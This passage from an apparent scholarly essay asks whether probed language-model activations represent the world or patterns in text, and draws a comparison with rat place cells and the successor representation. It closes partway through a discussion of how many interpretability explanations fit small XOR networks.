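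Names that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well. This suggests that where usage departs from colour, the activations follow usage, though 18 names are a small sample. Larger versions of BERT matched the colours better, with the match rising from 0.08 for the smallest to 0.24 for the largest on the same sentences. This result doesn't favour either target, because a model that captured usage more fully would also match colour better. GPT-4's colour ratings, described earlier, came much closer to people's, but it was rating numerical codes, which specify colours far more exactly than names do.

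The states a language model forms by learning about colour from text aren't necessarily about text. Abdou and colleagues point out that people blind from birth know a great deal about which colours are similar. They presumably learned much of this from what others said, but we wouldn't conclude that their beliefs are about words.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of language models. They gave the models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activations at the end of each name or headline. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places around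 the world but only 0.36 for places within New York City. More flexible probes did hardly any better.

They raised an objection to their own result. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in. A linear probe could then compute

latitude = Σ (average latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0),

where the sum covers all countries. This would put every French town at the centre of France and still score well. The model would have no map, because the probe would have learned where the countries are from its own training labels.

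To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was left out of training. For New York, where they left out whole boroughs, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because the model might also represent larger or overlapping groups of places.

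The test does even less to rule out the possibility that the structure represents text. Writing about Portugal resembles writing about Spain, since the two countries share a border and much of their history. A probe trained without any Portuguese towns could place one near Spain because of this similarity. Gurnee and Tegmark cite an earlier study by Louwerse and Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Text can therefore have a spatial structure even when the places it describes don't exist.

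In the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, with a correlation of 0.77. Fixing this neuron at different values changed which decade the model predicted after prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". When they switched off a neuron that tracked location, predictions got worse in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in Europe". The model therefore uses these neurons to predict text, but a neuron that tracked how people write about the 1980s could have the same effect as one that tracked the decade itself.

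*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data to look for smooth functions of date and location that a weighted sum can read from the activations, not only the date or coordinates themselves. It found such functions for both time and space in the smallest Llama-2 model. Its labels were again real dates and coordinates, so it did not test whether the activations represent those real values or what text says about them.

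### How much the words give away

A name's spelling can reveal a location. Garg measured how well a simple model could predict the same coordinates and dates from short sequences of letters in each name, then used this score as the floor for judging the probes. The last column shows how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score the probe closed.

| What the probe predicts | Spelling alone (R²) | Probe on Llama-2-70b (R²) | Share of gap recovered |
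|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The probes for world and US places recover far more information than the spelling of the names provides. The New York result doesn't show the same, because borough names and numbers in the place names could explain the whole score. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities, since the largest model did relatively well on New York. Garg notes that larger models might simply make better use of the borough names and numbers.

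If a model's internal state predicts Lyon's location better than the spelling of "Lyon" does, the model has added something it learned in training. But it learned that from text, so its internal state may represent what people write about Lyon rather than where Lyon is. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this possibility using static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, as fastText does. These embeddings predicted much of the same information about places and years of death as language models do. Embeddings with a separate vector for each Wikipedia entry, which distinguish places that share a name, did as well as a small language model on places and as well as Llama-2-7b on years of death.

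The language models still did better on several tasks. Where the paper could examine their advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, not from ordering them within a country or century. Richer word associations would produce this pattern. Writing about any French town is likely to mention French institutions, which helps identify the country but doesn't show whether the town is north or south of Lyon. This pattern is the best evidence here against a detailed map, although it doesn't show that the models use only word associations.

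Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such structures can arise from text. How often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. If we number the months from 1 to 12, we can write this as

M(i, j) = c(i − j),

where M is how often months i and j appear together and we count round the year, so that December is next to January. The main patterns in a table of this form are waves. If nearby months appear together most, the slowest waves give month k the coordinates

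(cos 30k°, sin 30k°),

which puts the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that this kind of symmetry shapes the vectors in word-embedding models, and find that their predictions also match large language models. The same approach explains why years form a smooth line and why probes can read the coordinates of cities.

The geometry persisted, in vectors of moderate length, even after the researchers removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They prove that this should happen if a hidden variable controls which words appear together. For months, that variable could be the time of year, since January also appears with "snow" and July with "beach". The wider pattern in the text therefore has a cause in the world. Someone who thinks a representation's causes determine its content could say that the vectors represent the seasons. Someone who thinks its use determines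 its content would still have to ask whether the model succeeds because the vectors match the seasons or because they match the text.

### Truth and facts about the user

Truth allows a more direct test of whether a model represents the world or a textual proxy for it. Marks and Tegmark reported that linear probes can read from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Garg compared their results with those of a classifier that used only the words and letters of each statement. On comparisons of numbers, that classifier was 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe's high accuracy there is no evidence that the model represents truth. Training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another is more informative.

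| Probe trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Locations of cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Locations of cities, without "not" | Locations of cities, with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

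Guessing would score 50%. In the third row, the probe on the larger model fails on negations, as did the probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested. A probe trained only on statements without "not" could learn how strongly a city is associated with a country. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is in Japan" is false, so association works as a sign of truth. Adding "not" reverses which statement is true but leaves the association unchanged, so a probe that relied on association would score below 50%.

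Training probes on both kinds of statement removes this shortcut, and the resulting probes worked almost perfectly on translations. Truth therefore explains these results better than wording or simple association does. The tests don't distinguish truth from agreement with most of the training text, because the two rarely differ for familiar facts about cities and Spanish words.

Garg's results are less favourable to the claim that models represent facts about their users. Published probes had predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg's classifier reached 92% to 98% using only the wording of the conversations, which contained many clues because two language models had written them while playing users with known attributes. When Garg trained the classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's, accuracy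 fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that some of the clues came from the model's writing style. Since the wording alone was enough for similar accuracy, we can't tell from the original scores whether Llama-2-Chat represents facts about its users.

### Numbers as quantities and as digits

Sometimes two targets visibly mix. The digits "911" can stand for a quantity, or they can be just a string, as in a phone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of digits we have to add, remove or replace to turn one number into the other. The other measure depends on size and, apart from a tiny correction to allow for zero, is

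size distance = 1 − (smaller number / larger number).

| Pair | Edit distance | Size distance |
|---|---|---|
| 785 and 685 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 785 and 791 | 2 | 0.01 |

Size distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance alone about 21%. Together they explained 73%. The separate figures add up to 82%, so the two measures overlap by about 9 percentage points, because numbers of similar size often share digits. Each measure also explains some variation that the other doesn't.

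Context changed how much each measure explained. When the prompt marked the numbers as integers, using the programming notation int(785), size explained about 65% and edit distance 16%. When it marked them as strings, with str(785), size explained 41% and edit distance 31%.

Marjieh and colleagues also trained linear probes to read size distance and edit distance from Llama-3.1-8b's activations just before it gave its rating. The size probe's readings had a correlation of 0.92 with size distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit probe's readings had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with size distance. The model therefore seems to hold two partly separate comparisons rather than one state with two contents. The probes read these comparisons after the model had seen both numbers, so they don't show how its activations for individual numbers are arranged.

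The mixture can affect decisions. In one test, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a required concentration of 785. On questions like this, Llama-3.1-8b wrongly chose the number with more digits in common 37% of the time, rising to 47% for five-digit numbers. GPT-4o's corresponding error rates were only 0.02% and 0.41%.

In this test, matching size explains the right answers and matching digits explains the wrong ones. But a model that predicts text also has to copy phone numbers and product codes, which depends on their digits rather than their size. Training could therefore have made both structures useful, with size as the target for some tasks and the digit string for others.

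### An experiment to separate text from world

To find out which match a model exploits, Williams proposes changing one match without changing the other in the same way. The experiment would work roughly as follows:

1. Choose a domain where text and world differ. Williams suggests countries and their capitals, because writers probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja.
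2. Adjust the activations in one layer so that the relations among them better fit the real country–capital pairs. In a separate run, adjust them to better fit the pairs that appear together most often in text.
3. See which change improves the model more, by the standard it was trained on. For a model trained only on text, this is the probability it gives to the words that actually come next. After training on human feedback, it can be whether the answers are true.
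4. Repeat this at other layers, and with changes that make each match worse.

If the model uses the real pairs to work out its predictions, there should be a layer where improving the match with those pairs helps more than improving the match with text. Worsening the match with the pairs should also do more harm there.

The result would depend on which pattern in the text we choose as the rival. After "The capital of Australia is", most writers put "Canberra", even if they mention Sydney more often overall. The table also includes Williams's imagined case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it.

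| Candidate target | Australia | Poland after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Actual capital | Canberra | Kraków |
| City mentioned most with the country | Sydney | Warsaw |
| City that writers call the capital | Canberra | Warsaw |

In the Australia case, the actual capital is not the city mentioned most, but it is the city that writers call the capital. In the Poland case, the actual capital differs from the city that writers call the capital, but a model trained only on text then succeeds by predicting "Warsaw". The experiment could therefore show that such a model uses more than which names appear together, but it could not easily show that the model represents capitals rather than what people write about them.

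There could be exceptions if, as Williams suggests, a model imitates mistaken writers by starting from the truth and adjusting it. Making a middle layer represent the truth more accurately could then improve the model's predictions even of false sentences.

Søgaard imagines a text-trained model so good that training on human feedback leaves it unchanged. The models before and after this training are identical, but on some theories only the second refers to the world. In Williams's experiment, the same edits would affect both in the same way, but we would score them by different standards and might therefore assign them different targets. That difference would come from our choice of standard, so the experiment can't show whether training history should affect what a model represents.

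Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, carried out part of such an experiment. They trained probes to read the locations of cities from two smaller language models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They then changed the activations h in small steps,

h′ = h − ∂L/∂h,

where L is the error in the location that the probe reads. Each step moves the reading closer to the city's true location. Reversing the sign moves it further away.

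In one test, GPT-Neo had to complete sentences saying which country a city is in. Its accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true locations, but fell almost to zero after 80 steps away from them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do.

They also trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. When they moved Tokyo's activations towards the location of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell. The scores didn't change enough to alter the classifier's answer.

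These results show that the directions found by the probes affect what the model predicts, but Williams gives two reasons why they don't show which match it exploits. First, Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the true country, although both models had learned only to predict text. Second, they didn't try moving the activations towards a structure based on text, so we can't tell whether that would have helped more.

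The large drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because steps away from the true location have no natural stopping point and could push the activations into states the model doesn't normally produce. Random changes had no effect on the country classifier, but Chen and colleagues don't report the same check for sentence completion.

Naming a city's country is a weak test of a map, since word associations can reveal the country without revealing where in it the city lies. A better test would use ordinary text whose next words depend on finer distances, such as descriptions of train journeys or local weather. It could also use cities whose distance apart doesn't match how often they are mentioned together. London is much closer to Lille than to New York, for instance, but writers probably mention it more often with New York. Researchers could adjust the activations for many such cities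 to better fit the real distances, and separately make an equally large adjustment to better fit how often the cities appear together. They could then compare how much each adjustment improves the model's next-word predictions.

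## Place cells: a map of space or a map of what comes next

Neuroscientists who study rats have a problem much like the one with cities in text. A rat tends to visit nearby places one after the other, so brain activity that matches how close places are usually also matches the order in which the rat visits them. But mazes are easier to change than the world's text, and experimenters have built several in which the two relations differ.

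The vehicles are the rat's place cells, neurons in the brain's hippocampus. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. Place cells might represent where the animal is or where it is likely to go next.

### The cognitive map

The idea of a map in the brain is older than the discovery of place cells. In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman let rats learn where food was in a maze, then drastically changed the maze's shape. The rats still found their way efficiently to the same spot, as *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* describes. Rats that had memorized only a series of turns would have got lost, so Tolman proposed that his rats had formed a "cognitive map".

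In the 1970s, John O'Keefe recorded from the hippocampus of rats moving freely around a platform and found that different cells fired in different spots. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* describes a later finding that only a few dozen cells represented each location. In *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978), O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued that place cells supply the map Tolman had proposed.

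Williams suggests that place cells are the most famous example of a structural representation. A single cell just responds to a location, as the frog's cell responds to a fly. The structure comes from the links between cells, which tend to be stronger between cells for adjacent places, so their strength reflects how close the places are. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network "offline", while the rat stays where it is, and uses the links to find the shortest path to a goal. A brain that plans this way uses the relations among cells as well as the individual cells.

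But the links might instead record which places the rat visits one after the other, if cells strengthen their links when they fire in quick succession. The links would then match distance only because rats usually reach nearby places first.

### The successor representation

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, propose that a place cell's firing reflects how often, and how soon, the animal can expect to visit the cell's place. They borrow a tool from research on learning by reward, the successor representation. It divides the surroundings into separate places and uses these symbols:

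- T(s, s′) is the probability that an animal at place s will be at place s′ one step later. It depends on the walls and on the animal's habits.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to 1. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a future visit by γ.
- I is the identity matrix, which has a 1 wherever s and s′ are the same place and a 0 everywhere else.
- M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ for an animal now at s, with later visits weighted less.

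The present moment counts as a visit to the current place, which gives I. Visits one step later add γT, visits two steps later add γ²T², and so on:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

The sum equals the inverse because multiplying it by (I − γT) cancels every term except I. On this account, the row of M for the animal's current place gives the firing of all the cells at that moment. Each column gives one cell's firing at every place, which is its place field.

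Suppose γ is 0.5 and a rat always runs along a track from A to B to C, where the run ends. B is one step from C, so M(B, C) is 0.5. A is two steps from C, so M(A, C) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Rat's position | Cell for A | Cell for B | Cell for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The firing of the cell for C rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1 as the rat approaches C, so its field stretches backwards along the track. The cell for B fires at A but not at C, although both are one step from B. If the cells represented only location, we would have no reason to expect this difference.

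The two accounts also differ on what counts as an error. When the rat is at A, the cell for C already fires a little. That firing is at best imprecise if the cells represent the rat's location, but exactly right if they represent its future visits.

A table of expected visits would be useful because it makes rewards easy to predict. The value of being at s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′),

where R(s′) is the reward at s′ and the sum covers all places. If food worth 8 is at C, the values of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 8. If someone moves the food to B and the rat still runs the same way, they become 4, 8 and 0. The rat can work out the new values without learning M again.

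It can learn M by correcting its expectations a little after every step. Stachenfeld and colleagues' simulations start with each place predicting only itself, then correct a tenth of the error at each step. In our example, when the rat is at B, the firing of the cell for C would rise from 0 to 0.05 after one run, 0.095 after two, and eventually 0.5. The field should therefore grow backwards gradually over repeated runs.

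### Why recordings in an open box can't decide

The two accounts predict nearly the same firing when an animal wanders at random. Suppose a rat on a very long track is equally likely to step left or right, and γ is still 0.5. A cell then fires at about 1.15 in its own place, 0.31 one step away on either side, and 0.08 two steps away, so its field is symmetrical and fades with distance. The peak is above 1 because the rat may come back. In an open box, the same calculation gives roughly round fields like those of real place cells. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* concludes that a successor representation can contain knowledge of space without encoding anything inherently spatial.

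Reading the rat's position from the cells more accurately wouldn't show whether they represent its current place or the visits expected to follow. Because M has an inverse, no two of its rows are the same, so each place has its own pattern of expected visits. As long as the surroundings and the rat's habits stay the same, anyone who knows M can work out the expected visits from the place, or the place from the expected visits.

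An experiment has to change T while leaving the layout of the places alone.

| Change | If cells represent location | If cells represent expected visits |
|---|---|---|
| The rat always runs one way | Fields stay symmetrical | Fields stretch backwards |
| A door locks but looks the same | Fields stay the same | Fields near the door change |
| The rat starts to linger at a reward | Fields stay the same | Fields near the reward grow |
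| A teleporter links two distant places | Activity for the two places stays different | Activity for the two places becomes more alike |

### Running in one direction

The first prediction has a good deal of support. When rats run the same route repeatedly, the centre of a place field tends to shift against the direction of travel. *Functional Differences in the Backward Shifts of CA1 and CA3 Place Fields* reports that this shift depends on NMDA receptors, which suggests it involves lasting strengthening of connections between cells. Mehta and colleagues had proposed that such changes store the order of places along a well-learned route.

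But many fields don't shift. *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience* compared CA1 and CA3, two regions of the hippocampus, as animals explored a new environment. Half of the CA1 fields shifted steadily, most of them backwards, but only a third of the CA3 fields did. With a different test, *Place field dynamics in retrosplenial cortex compared to hippocampus* (2025) found a significant shift in only about 20% of CA1 fields. On the simplest predictive account, running one way should stretch every field that the rat approaches from further back.

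The form of the shift also doesn't fully match the predictive account. Fields in CA1 became wider and more lopsided, as predicted, but some also moved as a whole. In the basic model, a cell always fires most at its own place, because an animal anywhere else has to reach that place before its visits there can begin. Stachenfeld and colleagues show that noise, or uncertainty about location, could move the peak. They don't explain why fields that shifted on the first day tended to move back towards their original positions on the second, even though what the animal had learned about its route should still have held.

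Grid cells, which lie in a neighbouring region and fire at many regularly spaced places, also shift backwards in new environments. *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* (2025) reproduces this shift in a model where connections strengthen between cells that are active together, with a slight delay. Such a learning rule would produce the shifts whether or not any later process used them as predictions. The shifts are therefore good evidence that the firing partly fits future visits, but weaker evidence that it represents them.

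### Locking doors

In a maze where a new barrier forced rats to take a detour, Alvernhe and colleagues found that place fields near the barrier changed more than those further away. Fields in Stachenfeld and colleagues' predictive model change in the same way. This match doesn't clearly favour the predictive account, because a barrier also adds a wall and changes how rats move, and either can alter a place cell's firing.

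Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, removed both problems. They arranged four identical boxes in a square and joined them with spring-loaded doors that rats could push open. Small locks at the top of each door could block it in one direction or both, and a locked door looked and felt the same as an unlocked one until a rat pushed it. A bell told the rat which box had food. In each series of five sessions, all the doors opened both ways in the first two and the last. In the third and fourth, either one door was locked both ways or all four opened only one way.

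The rats learned the changes quickly. Within the first quarter of a session, about six minutes, they were pushing locked doors less often than open ones. Duvelle and colleagues compared the firing of CA1 place cells before and after the change, using only periods when the rats were foraging inside a box, so that new routes between boxes couldn't affect the result.

The fields hardly changed. In the sessions with a single locked door, only 13 of 261 place cells changed in a way that could reflect the lock, no more than changed between two sessions with all the doors open. Of the 56 cells with a field within 25 centimetres of the locked door, three changed in this way. Fields near locked doors didn't shrink, move or change in firing rate, and the one-way doors gave similar results. Using maps of the cells' firing from before the doors were changed, the researchers could tell which quarter of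 which box a rat was in just as well afterwards.

This is the strongest evidence against the predictive account of CA1. The test is weakened, though, because the rats spent most of their time inside one box, so a cell on the far side of a door had few expected visits even before the door locked. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the predictive account might do better where animals repeat the same routes. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025), a later analysis of recordings from a four-room maze with locking doors, also found some new place fields at a recently locked door, which appeared after the cells had fired there during replay.

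### Replay around barriers

Replay is a rapid sequence of place-cell firing that traces a path through places the animal isn't visiting. It often happens while the animal has stopped. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, recorded it in a square arena with nine food wells. Before each session they put six barriers into 12 possible slots, which allows 924 layouts. The barriers were made of clear bars that rats could see and smell through, so a new layout changed the available routes much more than it changed the arena's appearance.

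The replayed paths went around the barriers. Widloski and Foster scored how well each session's replays fitted the real barrier layout and each of the 923 other layouts. In 27 of 31 sessions, the real layout scored higher than at least 95% of the others. The replays adapted quickly, even in rats that had already experienced dozens of conflicting layouts in the same arena.

Most place fields stayed in the same place. When the researchers compared individual cells across neighbouring sessions, 58% of the comparisons met their test for stability. The activity of the whole population was stable at 87% of locations. Some of the remaining cells seemed to respond to the barriers. Their firing near a barrier changed when the barrier moved and reverted when it moved back.

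A network of cells can therefore match two structures at once, each through a different relation among the cells. Two cells' fields overlap if their places are close together, even with a barrier between them. But the time between the two cells' firing in replay depends on whether the rat can get directly from one place to the other. Widloski and Foster found this effect even when they analysed only the cells with stable fields. We have to say which relation we mean before we can say whether "the map" is about space or about available routes.

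We also need to know whether the brain uses the replayed paths. Rats were more likely to go to a session's regular food well when a replay had ended there, which is consistent with replay having a role in planning but doesn't prove it. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* points out that replay might only reflect the animal's recent experience.

Flexible replay isn't clear support for the successor representation either. M combines the layout with the animal's habits, so a new barrier can make much of it wrong at once. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* instead reproduces replay around barriers by storing the open space separately from the barriers. This also fits better with place fields that stay the same when barriers move.

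### Rewards

Animals linger near rewards, so under the predictive account, place cells should fire more there. In a study by Hollup and colleagues, rats swam around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. The segment containing the platform had the most place-field centres, and the segment just before it had the second most. The successor model predicts this asymmetry, but it also predicts larger fields near the platform, and the observed fields were about the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that their account of rewards is incomplete.

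Other cells seem to follow the reward. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A Dedicated Population for Reward Coding in the Hippocampus*, found a group of cells that fired at rewards in different places and kept this role in different environments. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, moved a hidden reward while mice ran through virtual environments. Some CA1 cells shifted their firing fields to keep the same position relative to the reward. Neither of the original accounts predicts this, because a cell that represents a fixed place, or future visits to one, should still fire most at that place after the reward moves.

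What a place cell represents can change. In *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1*, Qian, Li and Magee (2025) found that about as many cells were tied to positions in space as to a goal when the environment was familiar. In a new environment, most were tied to the goal, because cells that had been tied to space switched. Individual cells received both kinds of input, and the balance between the inputs correlated with whether the cell was tied to space or to the goal.

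Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues, in *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus* (2026), followed CA1 cells in seven mice for weeks. A mouse touched a square on one side of a screen, waited, touched the square on the other side, and then ran to the back of the box for a milkshake. Of 225 tracked cells that responded to the reward, 47 fired gradually earlier from session to session, about four times as many as chance would produce. By later sessions, 28 of the 47 fired early enough to count as responding to the run to the reward or the touch on the screen instead.

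That looks like prediction, but it could be prediction of future places or of future rewards, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. The share of cells responding to the reward fell as the mice gained experience, whereas the successor representation tends to keep or increase the number of fields at a reward. Yaghoubi and colleagues got a closer match from a model in which place fields move to reduce errors in predicting the reward's value.

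### Habitual routes

Rats also run along walls and pause in corners without being trained to, so a rat in one corner will probably soon be in another. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues, 2026) uses these habits to compare CA1 with the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus.

They built three models of cells in a square box. One calculated expected visits from the paths of real rodents, which tended to follow walls, another from random paths without that tendency, and the third had ordinary place fields with no prediction. To compare each model with recordings, they divided the box into nine squares, measured how similar a cell's firing patterns were in each pair of squares, and averaged the results over many cells. The table shows the correlation between each model's averages and those of real cells.

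| Model | Fit to subiculum | Fit to CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits, real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Expected visits, random paths | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Place fields only | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The model with real paths fitted significantly better than the other two in the subiculum, but none of the differences was significant in CA1. The same model also explained why some cells in the subiculum fire at several corners of a box. In a square box, 5% of the model's cells met the test for this, compared with 7% of recorded cells and none of the ordinary place fields.

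The two regions seem to predict over different time spans. The best value of γ was 0.995 for the subiculum and 0.9 for CA1. M reaches roughly 1 / (1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 200 steps for the subiculum and 10 for CA1. The model took 10 to 12 steps a second, so these are about 20 seconds and 1 second.

The tie in CA1 doesn't favour location, because the two accounts are hard to tell apart in open boxes like these. The subiculum model also builds its predictions from simulated place fields, so it assumes, rather than tests, that CA1 supplies something like location.

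### Sequences, smells and a virtual city

Activity in the hippocampus also seems to reflect relations between things that have no location, which we wouldn't expect if it mapped only physical space. Stachenfeld and colleagues discuss a study in which people watched a series of abstract pictures during a brain scan. The order came from a random walk through a network in which some pictures formed tightly linked groups. Activity in the hippocampus became more alike for pictures in the same group, as the successor representation predicts. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) taught people a sequence of four items and found activity with successor-like properties in both the hippocampus and the visual cortex, so this kind of prediction isn't limited to the brain's navigation system.

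Single cells can also respond to non-spatial things. In *Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity in the hippocampus creates non-spatial representations during learning* (2025), CA1 cells in mice developed stable responses to particular smells during a memory task.

One study separated distance from travel time. People explored a virtual city in which teleporters connected some distant places, while other pairs of places were joined only by long, winding paths. Hippocampal activity became more similar for objects that were close in space and for objects that were close in travel time. Each effect remained after the researchers controlled for the other. Stachenfeld and colleagues say that the successor representation predicts this combination. But a mixture of some cells that track distance and others that track travel time would also produce it, because a scanner measures the combined activity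 of many cells.

### What place cells represent

Location is the best-supported candidate for what CA1 place cells represent when they fire as an animal explores. Most place fields stay the same when routes change, even when the animal clearly knows about the change. If a match counts only when it helps to explain success, those fields can't get their content from matching the connections between rooms. In Duvelle's maze, rats avoided locked doors even though their place fields didn't change, so the information the rats used must have come from elsewhere.

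Someone who favours the predictive account could say that the cells still represented future visits but were out of date. Such a map can look identical to a correct map of locations. But the rats changed their behaviour within minutes, and they had two sessions, about 45 minutes, to update the map.

The predictive account can also be defended by proposing that CA1 predicts only a very short way ahead. As γ approaches 0, M approaches I and each cell fires only at its own place, so the predictive account becomes the spatial one. A small γ therefore makes the predictive account hard to refute, but leaves little difference between the two. Even predicting one second ahead should affect firing right beside a door, where Duvelle and colleagues found no change.

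A mixed answer fits more of the evidence than either map alone. The subiculum may represent likely future places while CA1 mostly represents the present one. Within CA1, some cells follow rewards or barriers, and the order of firing in replay follows the available routes. Qian and colleagues' results give reason not to divide the cells into permanent types, but we can still say what a cell follows at a given time. A pluralist about content could also say that one cell represents both location and future visits. On that view, a cell whose field stays the same after a door locks represents location correctly but future visits incorrectly.

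The most general proposal is that the hippocampus maps relations between whatever states matter for a task, with places as only one kind of state. This would explain the responses to pictures and smells. But almost any result fits the proposal unless researchers specify the states and the relation in advance. If the relation is "can come next", stable place fields beside locked doors are evidence against the proposal, at least for CA1. Using "is near" instead would require a different sense of "near" to explain the responses to pictures.

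### Designing environments that separate the targets

In an open box, a map of space and a map of what comes next carry the same information, so recording from thousands more cells there could not show which one place cells represent. Researchers made progress by building places where the two maps differ and by changing one thing at a time. An ordinary wall changes both the shape of a room and the routes through it, but a hidden lock changes only the routes. The effects of rewards are still hard to interpret because moving a reward changes where an animal goes, how fast it runs and what it is looking for.

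Locking doors would also be a good test of the mixed verdict. Duvelle and colleagues recorded only from CA1, and they name the subiculum as one place the brain might track connections. If Bennett and colleagues are right that activity in the subiculum predicts about 20 seconds ahead, its fields should change after a door locks, especially in a version of the maze where rats often run from box to box. Recording both regions in the same rats would show whether one changes while the other stays the same. Researchers could then disrupt activity in the subiculum and see whether the rats go back to pushing locked doors. If they did, but still knew which box they were in, that would be evidence that rats actually use the match between subiculum activity and the available routes.

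## How many explanations survive tests on a network's internals

Researchers can set any activation in an artificial network to any value and rerun the network as often as they like, whereas they can disrupt a rat's brain only roughly. This control might be enough to rule out all but one explanation of what happens inside the network. For very small networks, researchers can check by listing every explanation of a certain kind and counting how many pass the tests.

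### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions. One was XOR, which takes two inputs, each on or off, and gives 1 if exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. A network could compute whether at least one input is on and whether at least one is off, then give 1 if both are true. Other steps lead to the same answers, so an explanation has to identify which steps the network uses and where in the network they take place.

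Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. One was to find circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and then work out which logical step each neuron could be performing. The other was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another. To test whether a neuron holds "not both on", for example, a researcher would:

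1. Run the network with one input on and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it again with both inputs on, but set the neuron to the recorded activation.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. "At least one on" is true and "not both on" has become true, so the algorithm gives 1.
4. Check whether the network also gives 1.

An explanation passes perfectly if the network and the algorithm agree for every such pair of inputs.

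One XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had 85 perfect circuits, and the circuits had an average of about 536 possible sets of logical steps each. The researchers also started from algorithms instead of circuits, but tested only two. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place their steps in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working circuits.

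The counts make some of these disagreements look more serious than they are. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit. Each interpretation divides each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s at some cut-off. The table shows how two cut-offs lead to different accounts of what the same neuron computes.

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Low cut-off: "not both on" | High cut-off: "neither on" |
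|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | Highest | 1 | 1 |
| One on | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both on | Lowest | 0 | 0 |

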